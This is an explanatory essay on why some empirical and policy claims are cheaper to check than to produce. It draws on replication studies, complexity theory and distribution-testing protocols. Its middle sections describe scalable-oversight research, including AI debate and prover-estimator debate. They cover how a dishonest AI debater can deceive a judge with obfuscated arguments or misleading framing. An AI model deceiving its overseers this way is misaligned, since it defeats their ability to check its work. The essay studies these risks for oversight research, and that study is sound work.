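# When checking is easier than producing: empirical and policy claims

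## What it means for a claim to be cheaper to check than to produce

Some conclusions take a lot of work to reach but very little to confirm. The usual example is a Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but which anyone can check in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits. Other conclusions are also hard to check. An economist who wants to know whether a job-training programme raised its participants' earnings needs data, a method and months of work, and a sceptic may need nearly as much to be sure of the answer. Most people who act on research did not do it themselves, so it matters to them which conclusions are easy to check.

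### Production cost and checking cost

A claim is cheaper to check than to produce when establishing whether it is right or wrong takes fewer resources (money, time, data and skill) than reaching it did. The lower the ratio of resources needed for checking to those needed for production, the more a sceptic saves by starting from someone else's answer.

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, written about the training of AI systems, gives examples with very different ratios of checking effort to producing effort. The ratio is far below one for a Sudoku, because a solver tries many candidate digits while a checker reads nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes once each. It is about one for the sum of two 900-digit numbers, because the obvious way to be sure of every digit is to do the addition again. The essay puts some data-processing programs in the same class, since following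 another person's code closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing it. That example matters for economics, where most empirical results come out of such code. The ratio is far above one for a new diet ("eat only bison and broccoli"), because anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

The diet claim has an enormous ratio of checking effort to production effort because the proposer only guessed. If the proposer had run a ten-year trial first, the production effort would include that trial, and the ratio for a sceptic who repeated it would be near one. The ratio therefore depends on both the claim and how someone arrived at it, and it is highest for claims that took no effort to produce.

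Preparation can also make checking easier. A teacher with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition in minutes, and a programmer with a good set of test cases can check a piece of code without reading it. But someone first has to write the key or the tests. If the preparation takes an amount of work *F* and each check afterwards takes *c*, then checking *n* claims takes an average of *F*/*n* + *c* per claim. This works well for exams, where *n* is large. A government that asks one question about one programme has an *n* of about one, so it can't spread the preparation over many checks. Whether checking is generally easier than producing is disputed, but a general rule would not settle a particular case like this one.

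### Certificates, one-sided checks and the two ways to be wrong

Sometimes the person making a claim can make it easy to check by providing a certificate, such as an example, a proof or a data file. For example, finding a divisor of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but someone who has found one can write down 83 × 97, and a single multiplication then confirms that 8,051 is not prime. The nearest equivalent in empirical research is the replication package, the data and code that many journals now require authors to post. It certifies less than the multiplication does, because a working package shows that the published number follows from the posted data and code but not that the data are reliable.

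A one-sided check can refute a claim or confirm it, but not both. If two 900-digit numbers end in 7 and 5, their sum must end in 2. A proposed sum that ends in 4 is therefore wrong, which takes almost no work to see, but one that ends in 2 may still have an error in any other digit. Trying a few small divisors, by contrast, can only confirm the claim that 8,051 is not prime. Finding a divisor would prove the claim, but 2, 3, 5 and 7 all fail, and that leaves the question open.

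An imperfect check can pass a false claim or reject a true one. The probability that a claim that passes is true depends on both error rates and on the share of incoming claims that are false. Suppose a check misses 10 percent of false claims and wrongly rejects 5 percent of true ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, 865 claims pass and 10 of those are false, about 1 percent. If 500 of the 1,000 are false, 525 pass and 50 of those are false, nearly 10 percent. A claim that passes is about eight times as likely to be false in the second case, even though the check is the same.

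### Checking a conclusion or checking its derivation

Someone who checks a Sudoku looks only at the finished grid, so it doesn't matter whether the solver reasoned, guessed or copied. Checking a conclusion directly like this requires that the checker can see whatever would make the conclusion true.

Nobody can check the training programme's effect directly. The effect is the difference between what the trainees earned and what they would have earned without the training, and no dataset contains the second figure. The checker has to review the derivation instead: where the data came from, what the code did to them, and which people were compared. This is a weaker test. Even a correct calculation can still lead to a false conclusion if the data are bad. And finding a serious coding error removes a reason to believe the claim but doesn't show that it is false, because a faulty calculation can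 still reach a true conclusion.

### Significance, confidence intervals and power

Empirical results also contain chance error, even when the researchers did everything right. For example, a study might estimate that a training programme raised earnings by 5 percent, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2 percentage points.

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce an estimate that far from zero when the true effect is zero. By convention, "rarely" means less than 5 percent of the time, which in a large sample requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate here is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so if the programme did nothing, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 1.2 percent of the time. This figure is the p-value, which people often misread as the probability that the programme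 did nothing.

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 1.1 to 8.9 percent. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. The 5 percent estimate is therefore compatible with an effect barely worth having and with one nearly twice as large.

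Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect if there is a real effect of a given size. If the programme truly raises earnings by 5 percent, a study with a standard error of 2 percentage points has a power of about 70 percent. With a quarter as many participants, the standard error doubles and the power drops to about 24 percent. Someone who rejects the claim whenever the smaller study finds "no significant effect" would therefore reject it about three times out of four, even though it is true.

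All of this assumes that the researchers ran one analysis and reported it. If someone tries 20 independent analyses of a programme that has no effect, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The real figure is usually lower because different analyses of one dataset overlap, but a reader who sees only the successful analysis can't tell how many others were tried. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, warned that AI coding agents make this kind of search fast and cheap, and widen the range of researchers' choices that stay hidden from readers.

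### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

Researchers can redo a study in three ways, each of which tests something different. The Institute for Replication, which organises teams of researchers to recheck published work in the social sciences, has set out definitions that fit most current usage. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, McManus and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as computationally reproducible if the original data and procedures give the original results, robust if the results survive other reasonable analytical decisions on the same data, and replicable if the results recur in new data.

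The corresponding activities are reproduction, reanalysis and replication. For the training programme, a reproduction means running the original code on the original data to see whether the result is 5 percent. A reanalysis might leave out the highest earners or adjust differently for age and schooling. A replication would study another group of trainees.

Older writing does not follow this terminology. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) noted that disciplines use the two terms in its title differently, which causes confusion. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) adopted the same three-way division as the Institute and acknowledged that several of the Center's own well-known "reproducibility projects" had collected new data and so were replications. Dreber and Johannesson's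 *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* makes finer distinctions, with three types that use the original data and two that use new data.

### The layers of a policy conclusion

Someone who quotes "This training programme raised earnings by 5 percent" as a reason to set up the programme somewhere else is making about five claims, and each takes a different amount of work to check.

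1. The data are genuine. The earnings records exist and describe the people they are supposed to describe. With a public dataset, a checker can download the file again and compare. With a survey that the authors ran themselves, someone may have to go back to the respondents. Of the replication packages that Brodeur and colleagues examined, only about 30 percent included the raw data and the code that cleaned them, so checkers mostly start from a file that the authors have already processed.
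2. The code ran correctly. Rerunning it is often cheap, but a rerun repeats the authors' mistakes along with everything else. The Institute's teams found coding errors in about 25 percent of 110 recent articles from leading journals, including observations duplicated on a large scale and a mislabelled treatment variable. Finding errors like these takes someone who reads the code.
3. The estimate is stable. This calls for reanalysis, and for a person who knows which alternatives are reasonable. In the same project 72 percent of the originally significant estimates stayed significant, with the same sign, under other analytical choices. Teams spent an average of 13 active days on reproduction and reanalysis together, though the time varied a great deal.
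4. The comparison shows cause. People who sign up for training may be more ambitious than people who do not, and would perhaps have earned more anyway. Ambition is not in the file, so neither a rerun nor a reanalysis can rule this out. If officials gave out places by lottery, a checker can inspect the records of the draw. Otherwise the conclusion rests on an assumption about things nobody measured, and it is not clear that any amount of money would buy a full check.
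5. The result holds in other places. Here the checker needs new data from those places, and pays something like the production cost all over again.

The checks near the top of the list mostly take less effort than those near the bottom, though confidential tax records, for example, can make the data harder to check than the code. Passing the easier checks does not reliably mean that a claim will pass the harder ones. The Center for Open Science, drawing on a large programme of repeated studies, reported that successful reproduction does not by itself imply successful replication.

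A single sentence in a paper can also combine claims about what the researchers did with a claim about the world. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, imagine a paper that reports downloading panel data (repeated observations of the same units) from the US Census Bureau, running a particular type of regression, and finding an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. They point out that each of these claims is either true or false. A checker can look for the download, read the code for the regression, and recompute the p-value from the estimate and its standard error. All three checks could pass even if the policy being studied had no effect.

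### Why the question is practical now

At least some kinds of research have become much cheaper to produce, and the cost of checking them has not obviously fallen as fast. Between January and April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich used AI agents to write 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes how the agents fetch public data, run the analysis and write the manuscript, with no manual data collection for individual studies. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, who generated the papers, could not afford the skilled labour to review them all, and did not know how good the papers were until they built automated checkers. At the Institute for Replication's average of 13 days per paper, one team would need about 50 years to check all 1,000. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the likely consequence: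 when the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the output, people come under pressure to use the output unverified. The growth in AI-written research is uneven so far. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that 25 to 50 percent of economics working papers contained AI writing by the summer, but finds less dramatic growth in submissions to journals and conferences. AI is also making some checks cheaper. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports on an automated workflow run on 4,452 published replication packages. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, and someone still has to work out which of those matter.

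## What complexity theory says about checking claims

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. It gives the most exact account of the difference between finding an answer and checking one. People who argue about how easily humans can check the work of AI systems often appeal to it. Its results are about mathematical problems, though, and only some apply to claims about an economy.

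### P, NP and coNP

A foundation has six grant applications, for 14, 23, 31, 38, 47 and 59 thousand dollars, and wants to know whether it can fund a set that totals exactly 108 thousand. Someone who has found the answer can write down 23, 38 and 47, and this list is a certificate because one addition confirms it. If the foundation has exactly 100 thousand to spend, no set works, but a person who says so has nothing comparable to hand over. The obvious way to check is to go through all 2⁶ = 64 combinations. With 60 applications, checking a "yes" still means adding at most 60 numbers, while there are 2⁶⁰ combinations to go through, more than a billion billion.

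Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. The grants problem is in NP, and most researchers believe it is not in coNP. Every problem in P is in both NP and coNP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly doesn't need a certificate.

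Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives an example that internet security depends on. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

These definitions describe the hardest cases, but some cases are easier. If all six applications were for even amounts and the budget were odd, one sentence would prove that no combination works. The belief about coNP is only that no kind of short certificate works for every "no" answer.

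### Questioning a prover

A certificate is written once, but a checker who can ask questions can verify more, especially if the questions depend on a secret coin flip. Suppose a taster says that two wines taste different, and the checker can't tell them apart. The checker flips a coin out of sight, pours one of the wines and asks which it is. If the wines differ, the taster is right every time. If they are the same, the taster is guessing, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. No written statement from the taster could be as convincing. The test can show only that the wines differ, because a taster who wanted them to seem identical could answer wrongly on purpose.

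In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a prover that may be very powerful but that it does not trust. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim with high probability, while any prover can convince it of a false claim only with low probability. IP is the class of problems that have such proofs with a polynomial-time checker, and PSPACE is the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. Since PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, a strong enough prover can convince a checker that no set of grants adds up to 100 thousand, even when there are thousands of applications.

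To turn the problem into arithmetic, the prover and checker build a polynomial that equals 1 for each set of grants that meets the budget and 0 for every other set. Its sum over all sets is the number that meet the budget, which the prover claims is zero.

1. The prover sends a short polynomial in one variable that describes how the total depends on the first grant.
2. The checker confirms that its value at 0 (leave the grant out) plus its value at 1 (include it) equals the claimed total.
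3. The checker picks a large random number, say 7,361, puts it in place of the 0 or 1 for the first grant, and asks the prover about the second grant.
4. After the last grant, no unknowns remain, and the checker evaluates the original polynomial once.

Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. A prover who lied about the total therefore almost certainly has to lie again in each round, and the verifier catches the lie in the last step.

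The method needs a formula that can be evaluated at numbers such as 7,361, even though the real choice was only between 0 and 1. If one step of the problem is "ask a lawyer whether this clause is fair", there is no such formula. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) discuss this limit in *How to Avoid Debate*. In computer science, an oracle is a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can see, such as human judgement or the web. IP = PSPACE does not hold in general for computations that consult an oracle, and Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no single-prover method covers all such computations. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the checker has to check every answer.

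Chen and colleagues get around this for results that a few wrong answers wouldn't change. Suppose the verdict on a contract with 10,000 passages changes only if more than 1 percent of an expert's judgements change. A dishonest prover then has to falsify more than 100 judgements to change the verdict, and a checker who asks the expert about 300 random passages has only about a 5 percent chance of missing all the false ones. The actual protocols also have to stop the prover from changing its answers between questions. Spot checks don't help with a verdict that one passage can overturn, such as "nothing in this contract exposes us to unlimited liability".

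### Debate between two provers

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes another approach, which is to add a second prover. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and narrow their disagreement step by step, until a human judge has only a small point to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value, the author traces through the function, and the critic disputes a single call to a code library. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is installed.

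Debate suits claims that alternate between "there is" and "for every". An example is the claim that there is a tax schedule that raises a billion dollars however people rearrange their income. One debater names a schedule, the other names the rearrangement that cuts its revenue most, and the judge works out the revenue for that one pair. With enough rounds, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, and unlike Shamir's result, this still holds when the judge consults an oracle. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that researchers who study AI oversight generally assume the task is in the polynomial hierarchy, the family of problems with a fixed number of such alternations. Nobody has shown that a typical policy question belongs to that family.

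According to Chen and colleagues, debate also requires debaters with equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them has to be truthful, which in turn assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. That assumption can fail when a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that both sides know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose on its own in early experiments with people.

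Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with it:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a human can judge.

If Bob suspects a flaw, he no longer has to find it. He can give low probabilities, and Alice loses unless she can point to a particular probability that is wrong. The theorem is that Bob can do this, on average, with not much more computation than Alice uses.

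A drawback of the protocol is that some true arguments lose. If an argument has 20 independent steps that must all hold, it has an 82 percent chance of being right when each step is 99 percent likely, but only 36 percent when each is 95 percent likely. A human judge can rarely tell 99 percent from 95, so the protocol guarantees a win only to stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their subclaims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. Even a mathematical proof, which is about as checkable as a claim gets, can therefore circulate with a mistake in it.

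*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) studies proofs in which the checker can return an AI prover to an earlier point in the conversation and ask it something else, which is impossible with a human witness.

### The dispute over "evaluation is easier than generation"

People disagree about whether any of this applies to checking in general. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. He concluded that people could leave alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended) to AI and spend their own time evaluating the results. His evidence includes NP problems, sports, smartphones, employees and academic papers.

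Some of these examples are easy to judge because people selected them for that. A sport that nobody could follow would have no spectators. Leike himself notes that low-quality products often flood the market when buyers can't judge quality, as with nutritional supplements.

Academic papers are a better test. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. Leike calls this rate incredibly high, but two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because two committees can easily miss the same coding error. The Institute for Replication's teams found such errors in articles that journals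 had already reviewed.

Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and evaluation gets harder when someone has deliberately hidden the flaw. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) asked whether anyone really has a good system for working out good economic policy, and answered that he didn't know.

Jason Wei makes a narrower claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely tracks the answer's quality, and answers can be ranked. Packing 11 hexagons into the smallest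 possible larger hexagon meets all five conditions, while estimating a job-training programme's effect on earnings meets perhaps only the first.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he also says that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. His evidence therefore comes almost entirely from verifiable tasks, so we can't tell from it how much worse training goes on other tasks. The law is still plausible, because training needs some signal of success. If it is right, AI will most reduce the effort of producing claims that were already easy to check.

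John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to the general principle that verification is easier than generation. He argued that people get this impression from thinking a lot about P and NP. But NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so they have only learned that verification is easier among problems where verification is easy. His counterexample was writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy to do, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

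The point about NP is correct. P ≠ NP, if true, would imply nothing about how many real questions resemble NP problems. The counterexample is weaker, because it compares writing one program of your own choice with judging any program that anyone could write. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, made roughly this point when he said that if he asked for a program that halts and got one he couldn't understand, he would send it back. He also said that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday experience, not from NP. His examples were that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

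Wentworth answered that reviewing is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that an adversary will look for the case that fools the checker. Christiano agreed that it is very hard to tell whether a piece of code has a security hole. But he said that confirming a correct report of a hole is usually easy, so AI systems could search for holes and people could confirm them. In entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, he had found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone had pointed them out.

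Christiano's argument is stronger on refutation, and debate works because of the same idea. But as another commenter noted, someone who finds and fixes problems one at a time never knows that none are left. Ordinary claims that something exists or does not exist have the same asymmetry. Also, sending the work back helps only when many different answers would be acceptable. A government that wants to know whether its training programme raised earnings can reject an unclear study, but it can't replace the question with an easier one.

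Another reply was that checking can never take more work than producing, because a checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem again. This is true if the producer solved the problem, but the argument doesn't apply if the producer guessed, as with the bison-and-broccoli diet. Even where it applies, it leaves open the possibility that checking takes as much work as producing.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth described the disagreement differently. His best guess was that Christiano thinks verification is generally "easy" in some sense, so almost anything could be delegated. A commenter replied that what matters is only whether checking is easier than producing. Flaws that a buyer missed in a refrigerator are a reason not to buy it only if building a better one would be easier than noticing them. This is a good answer about delegation, but for policy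 the absolute difficulty of checking matters too. A ministry that has to decide within three weeks gains little from a check that takes one year, even if the original study took ten.

### Where the analogy breaks for empirical claims

Another participant in that discussion observed that nobody can write down the function that determines which refrigerator is best, so choosing one isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense. Empirical and policy claims share this difficulty and have two others.

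In the grants problem, the input is the six amounts, which both the prover and the checker can read. The input to an empirical claim is some part of the world, and a dataset is only a record someone made of it. A checker who works from the dataset alone is therefore checking a claim about the dataset rather than about the world.

The condition an answer must meet is often vague too. "Adds up to 108" is exact, but "the programme works" doesn't specify for whom, after how long or compared with what. Researchers can replace it with something exact, such as average earnings two years after the offer of a place. Someone then has to judge whether that is still what the policymaker wanted to know, and no certificate settles this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when a debate verifies the right proposition, a debater can mislead the judge by how they frame truthful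 evidence.

Finally, the checker needs some evidence from a source the prover doesn't control. If every figure comes from the prover, a prover who invents a consistent set of figures will pass every consistency test. The question is how much independent evidence the checker needs.

### Proofs about data that nobody has written down

*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) gives a mathematical answer for one kind of claim, about a probability distribution that the checker can see only through random samples. For example, a country might have *N* = 1,000,000 product codes, with each purchase falling under one code. A retail data company knows the share of purchases under every code. The checker can't see the company's records but can sample purchases at random.

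The test should accept a true claim with probability at least two-thirds, and reject a claim that is far from true with probability at least two-thirds. Repeating the test reduces the error. "Far" refers to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of codes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no codes in common.

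To estimate how many codes are in use (the support size) or how evenly purchases are spread across them (the entropy), a checker working alone needs a number of samples that grows like *N*/log *N*, because a smaller sample may miss rare codes entirely. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) shows that with help from an untrusted prover who knows the distribution, a checker can verify a stated value using about √*N* samples and one exchange of messages.

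For *N* = 1,000,000, *N*/log *N* is about 72,000 (with the natural logarithm) and √*N* is 1,000. These are growth rates, not sample counts, and the √*N* result leaves out constants and powers of log *N*. Two extra factors of log *N* would raise 1,000 to about 190,000, more than the 72,000 for working alone. For *N* = 10¹², the same two factors would give about 760 million samples, against 36 billion alone. The theory therefore guarantees a saving for large enough *N*, but not for *N* = 1,000,000.

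A claim that limits a quantity from only one side can be much easier to check. Suppose the company says that at most 500,000 of the codes are in use. In Chiesa and Gur's method, the company hands over a list of those codes, and the checker rejects the claim if any sampled purchase has a code that isn't on the list. If every list of 500,000 codes would miss at least 10 percent of purchases, a checker who samples 44 purchases will reject the claim 99 percent of the time. The list is about 10 million bits long, a small file. But this method can't show that at least 500,000 codes are in use, because the company could pad the list with unused codes and the checker couldn't detect them by sampling purchases.

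### Why uniformity is hard to verify and non-uniformity is easy

Now suppose the company says that purchases are spread evenly over all 1,000,000 codes. A checker working alone needs on the order of √*N* samples to test this, because it has to look for repeated codes. A hundred purchases would almost certainly all have different codes whether they were spread evenly over all the codes or over only half of them, and without repeats the checker can't tell the two cases apart. At 1,000 samples, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a difference begins to show.

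A prover can't reduce this number, as Chiesa and Gur show. There is only one uniform distribution and the checker knows it, so the checker can work out everything an honest prover would say if the claim were true, and can play both parts. If the data are uniform, the simulated conversation ends in acceptance, as a real one would. If they are far from uniform, the simulated prover is defending a false claim, which a sound protocol rejects whatever the prover says. Any protocol with a prover therefore gives a test without one that uses the same number of samples, and every such test needs at least on the order of √*N* samples. Adding more provers who know the same distribution doesn't help either.

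Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, turned the claim around. A data seller rarely wants to prove that its data look like uniform noise. It wants to prove that they don't, and for that a constant number of samples is enough. Each round works like the wine test:

1. The checker secretly flips a coin.
2. On heads, the checker draws one real purchase and notes its code. On tails, the checker picks one of the 1,000,000 codes at random.
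3. The checker sends the code to the prover.
4. The prover guesses whether it came from the data or from the random pick.
5. The checker accepts the round if the guess is right.

The prover's best strategy is to say "data" whenever the code is at least as common in the data as under the uniform distribution. If *d* is the total variation distance between the data and the uniform distribution, this guess is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2. A dishonest prover can't do better, because *d* is by definition the largest advantage anyone can have in using a single draw to tell the two apart.

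The prover is right 75 percent of the time if purchases are spread evenly over half of the codes (*d* = 0.5), and 50 percent of the time if they are uniform over all of them. The checker can run 100 rounds and accept the claim of non-uniformity if at least 63 guesses are right, which keeps the chance of error below 1 percent in both cases. This takes at most 100 real purchases, even if there are a billion codes. Without a prover, the checker would need on the order of *N*/log *N* samples to tell distributions that are close to uniform from those that are far from it. Canonne and colleagues also give a more elaborate version in which an honest checker learns almost nothing about the seller's data beyond the truth of the claim.

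The coin has to stay secret, since a prover who saw it would always answer correctly. The samples also have to come from the real purchases, because if the company chose them, it could send whatever supported its claim. The checker also reveals some of its data to the prover. In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) studied checkers who must keep their samples confidential, as someone working with tax records might. They proved that under a strict enough privacy standard, secret coins give no real advantage in protocols with one exchange of messages.

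Canonne and colleagues extended their method to two data holders who each know only their own data and want to show that the two datasets differ. For the job-training programme, one could hold the trainees' earnings and the other the earnings of people who never enrolled, and a few samples could establish that the distributions are far apart. But the programme's effect depends on what the trainees would have earned without it. Nobody can sample those earnings, so none of these protocols can verify the effect.

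## Claims of existence, universal claims and claims of absence

Even when anyone can inspect the relevant facts, one observation can confirm some claims, while others require checking every case. Finding one school with lead pipes confirms the claim "Some school in this district has lead pipes," but confirming "No school in this district has lead pipes" requires inspecting every school. The difference comes from the logical form of the claim, so a checker can see it before collecting any data.

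### One example or one counterexample

Anyone who says that black swans exist can prove it by producing one. The bird is a certificate, because it can be checked in a minute even if finding it takes an expedition. A single black swan also refutes the universal claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

A claim of absence is a universal claim, because "there are no black swans" means that every swan is some other colour. "This pesticide does no harm to bees" and "this paper contains no errors" have the same form. If such a claim is false, a sceptic can refute it with one example, such as a hive killed by the pesticide or a faulty line of code, but supporters of a true claim usually have no comparable piece of evidence.

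Popper made this asymmetry the basis of a theory of science in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his book on the logic of science. A universal statement never follows from statements about single cases, but a single case can contradict it. If a theory implies a false prediction, it follows deductively that the theory is false. Popper therefore proposed to count a theory as scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this criterion, but "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" doesn't, because no observation could refute it. He thought of natural laws as prohibitions: "the more they prohibit the more they say". The conservation of energy, for example, prohibits perpetual motion machines.

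By this standard, a bare existence claim is not scientific. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, since failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Calling the claim unscientific sounds odd, because finding one unicorn would prove it, but adding a place and a time makes it refutable. Someone could check "A unicorn lives in this park" in an afternoon. Extra detail can also make the thing easier to find. Chemists looked for element 72 without success until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties.

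### What a single observation rests on

The black swan refutes the universal claim only if it really is a swan and really is black, not a white swan covered in oil. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that all experiments in physics have this kind of problem, because they can never test one hypothesis by itself, only a whole group of them (Gillies, 1995, *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*). *The Duhem-Quine Thesis Reconsidered* (2013) illustrates this with a cannonball. Predicting where it will land requires Newton's laws and also the ball's mass and shape, the angle of the cannon, the composition of the powder and the resistance of the air. If the ball lands 40 metres short of the prediction, something in the group is false, but logic alone isn't enough to identify which part. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge.

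Popper accepted that people can always save a theory from refutation by adding an assumption, changing a definition ("if it's black, it isn't a swan") or refusing to believe the observation. He replied that scientific method should forbid these moves even though logic allows them. One rule of this kind is to accept a new assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute. "The powder was damp" satisfies the rule if someone can fire the cannon again with dry powder.

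Thornton (2007), in *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis*, argues that the reply is unstable. On Popper's account, scientists accept reports of single observations partly by convention, and Thornton thinks this should have led Popper to Quine's position. Whoever is right, establishing a counterexample includes ruling out other explanations for it. This takes little work for a coding error that anyone can see on the screen, but much more for a counterexample to "raising the minimum wage never reduces employment". That counterexample would be a study that found a fall in employment, and someone would first have to check the study's data, code and causal assumptions.

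### Domains that someone can search in full

A universal claim about a finite set is in principle a list of claims about single cases. If the district has 120 schools, a checker can settle whether none has lead pipes by inspecting all 120. The checker also needs a complete list of schools, since an annexe missing from the register could have lead pipes.

A finite domain, such as the possible combinations of 60 grant applications, can still be too large to search. Other domains are unlimited. The claim "No job-training programme raises earnings for more than ten years" covers even programmes that nobody has designed yet. A researcher can make it checkable by narrowing it to the 38 programmes that one ministry ran between 2010 and 2020, but the narrower claim is less useful to a ministry that wants to try something new.

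### Mixed claims and statistical claims

Many policy claims combine "every" with "some". An example is "every region has some policy that would bring unemployment below 5 percent", in a country with 12 regions. A supporter can offer a certificate in the form of a list of 12 policies, one for each region, and the checker has 12 things to test. An opponent has no such certificate, because they have to name one region and show that no policy would work there, which is a claim of absence about an unlimited set of policies. If the claim covers every region that will ever exist, the supporter's list never ends either, and neither side has a short proof.

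Word order affects how much work it takes to check a claim. "Some policy would work in every region" is stronger than "In every region, some policy would work." Its supporter must name a single policy, and an opponent can rule that policy out by finding one region where it fails. In both versions "would work" is a causal claim, so testing a policy in each region may take a separate study.

No single case proves or refutes a statistical claim. A training programme can raise average earnings by 5 percent even if one trainee's earnings fall. Even 20 heads in a row do not strictly contradict the claim that a coin is fair. People who test such claims therefore need a cut-off, such as the conventional 5 percent significance level, and any cut-off will sometimes lead them to the wrong conclusion.

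### No cases in *n* trials

Suppose a surgeon has done 300 operations of a new type and no patient has died. The true death rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the operations are independent, the chance of no deaths in *n* operations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

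The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 300 operations the limit is 1 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use this "rule of three" when they read reports of zero complications in samples of more than 30. For a sample of 30, the rule gives a limit of 10 percent, and the exact figure is 9.5 percent.

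The limit shrinks as the number of trials grows but never reaches zero. Showing that a drug causes a particular side effect in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients takes about 30,000 patients without a case, while one well-documented case is enough to show that the side effect can happen. The rule also holds only if the trials resemble the cases people care about. A limit calculated from 300 operations on healthy 30-year-olds does not apply to frail patients.

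*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises relying on such limits. It recommends a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution that represents what people knew beforehand) and updates it with the data. When there are no cases, priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 300 operations without a death, a prior that treats all death rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1/302, or 0.33 percent. The Jeffreys prior, also common, gives 0.5/301, or 0.17 percent. Knowledge about similar operations, for instance, can settle which estimate is closer to the true rate.

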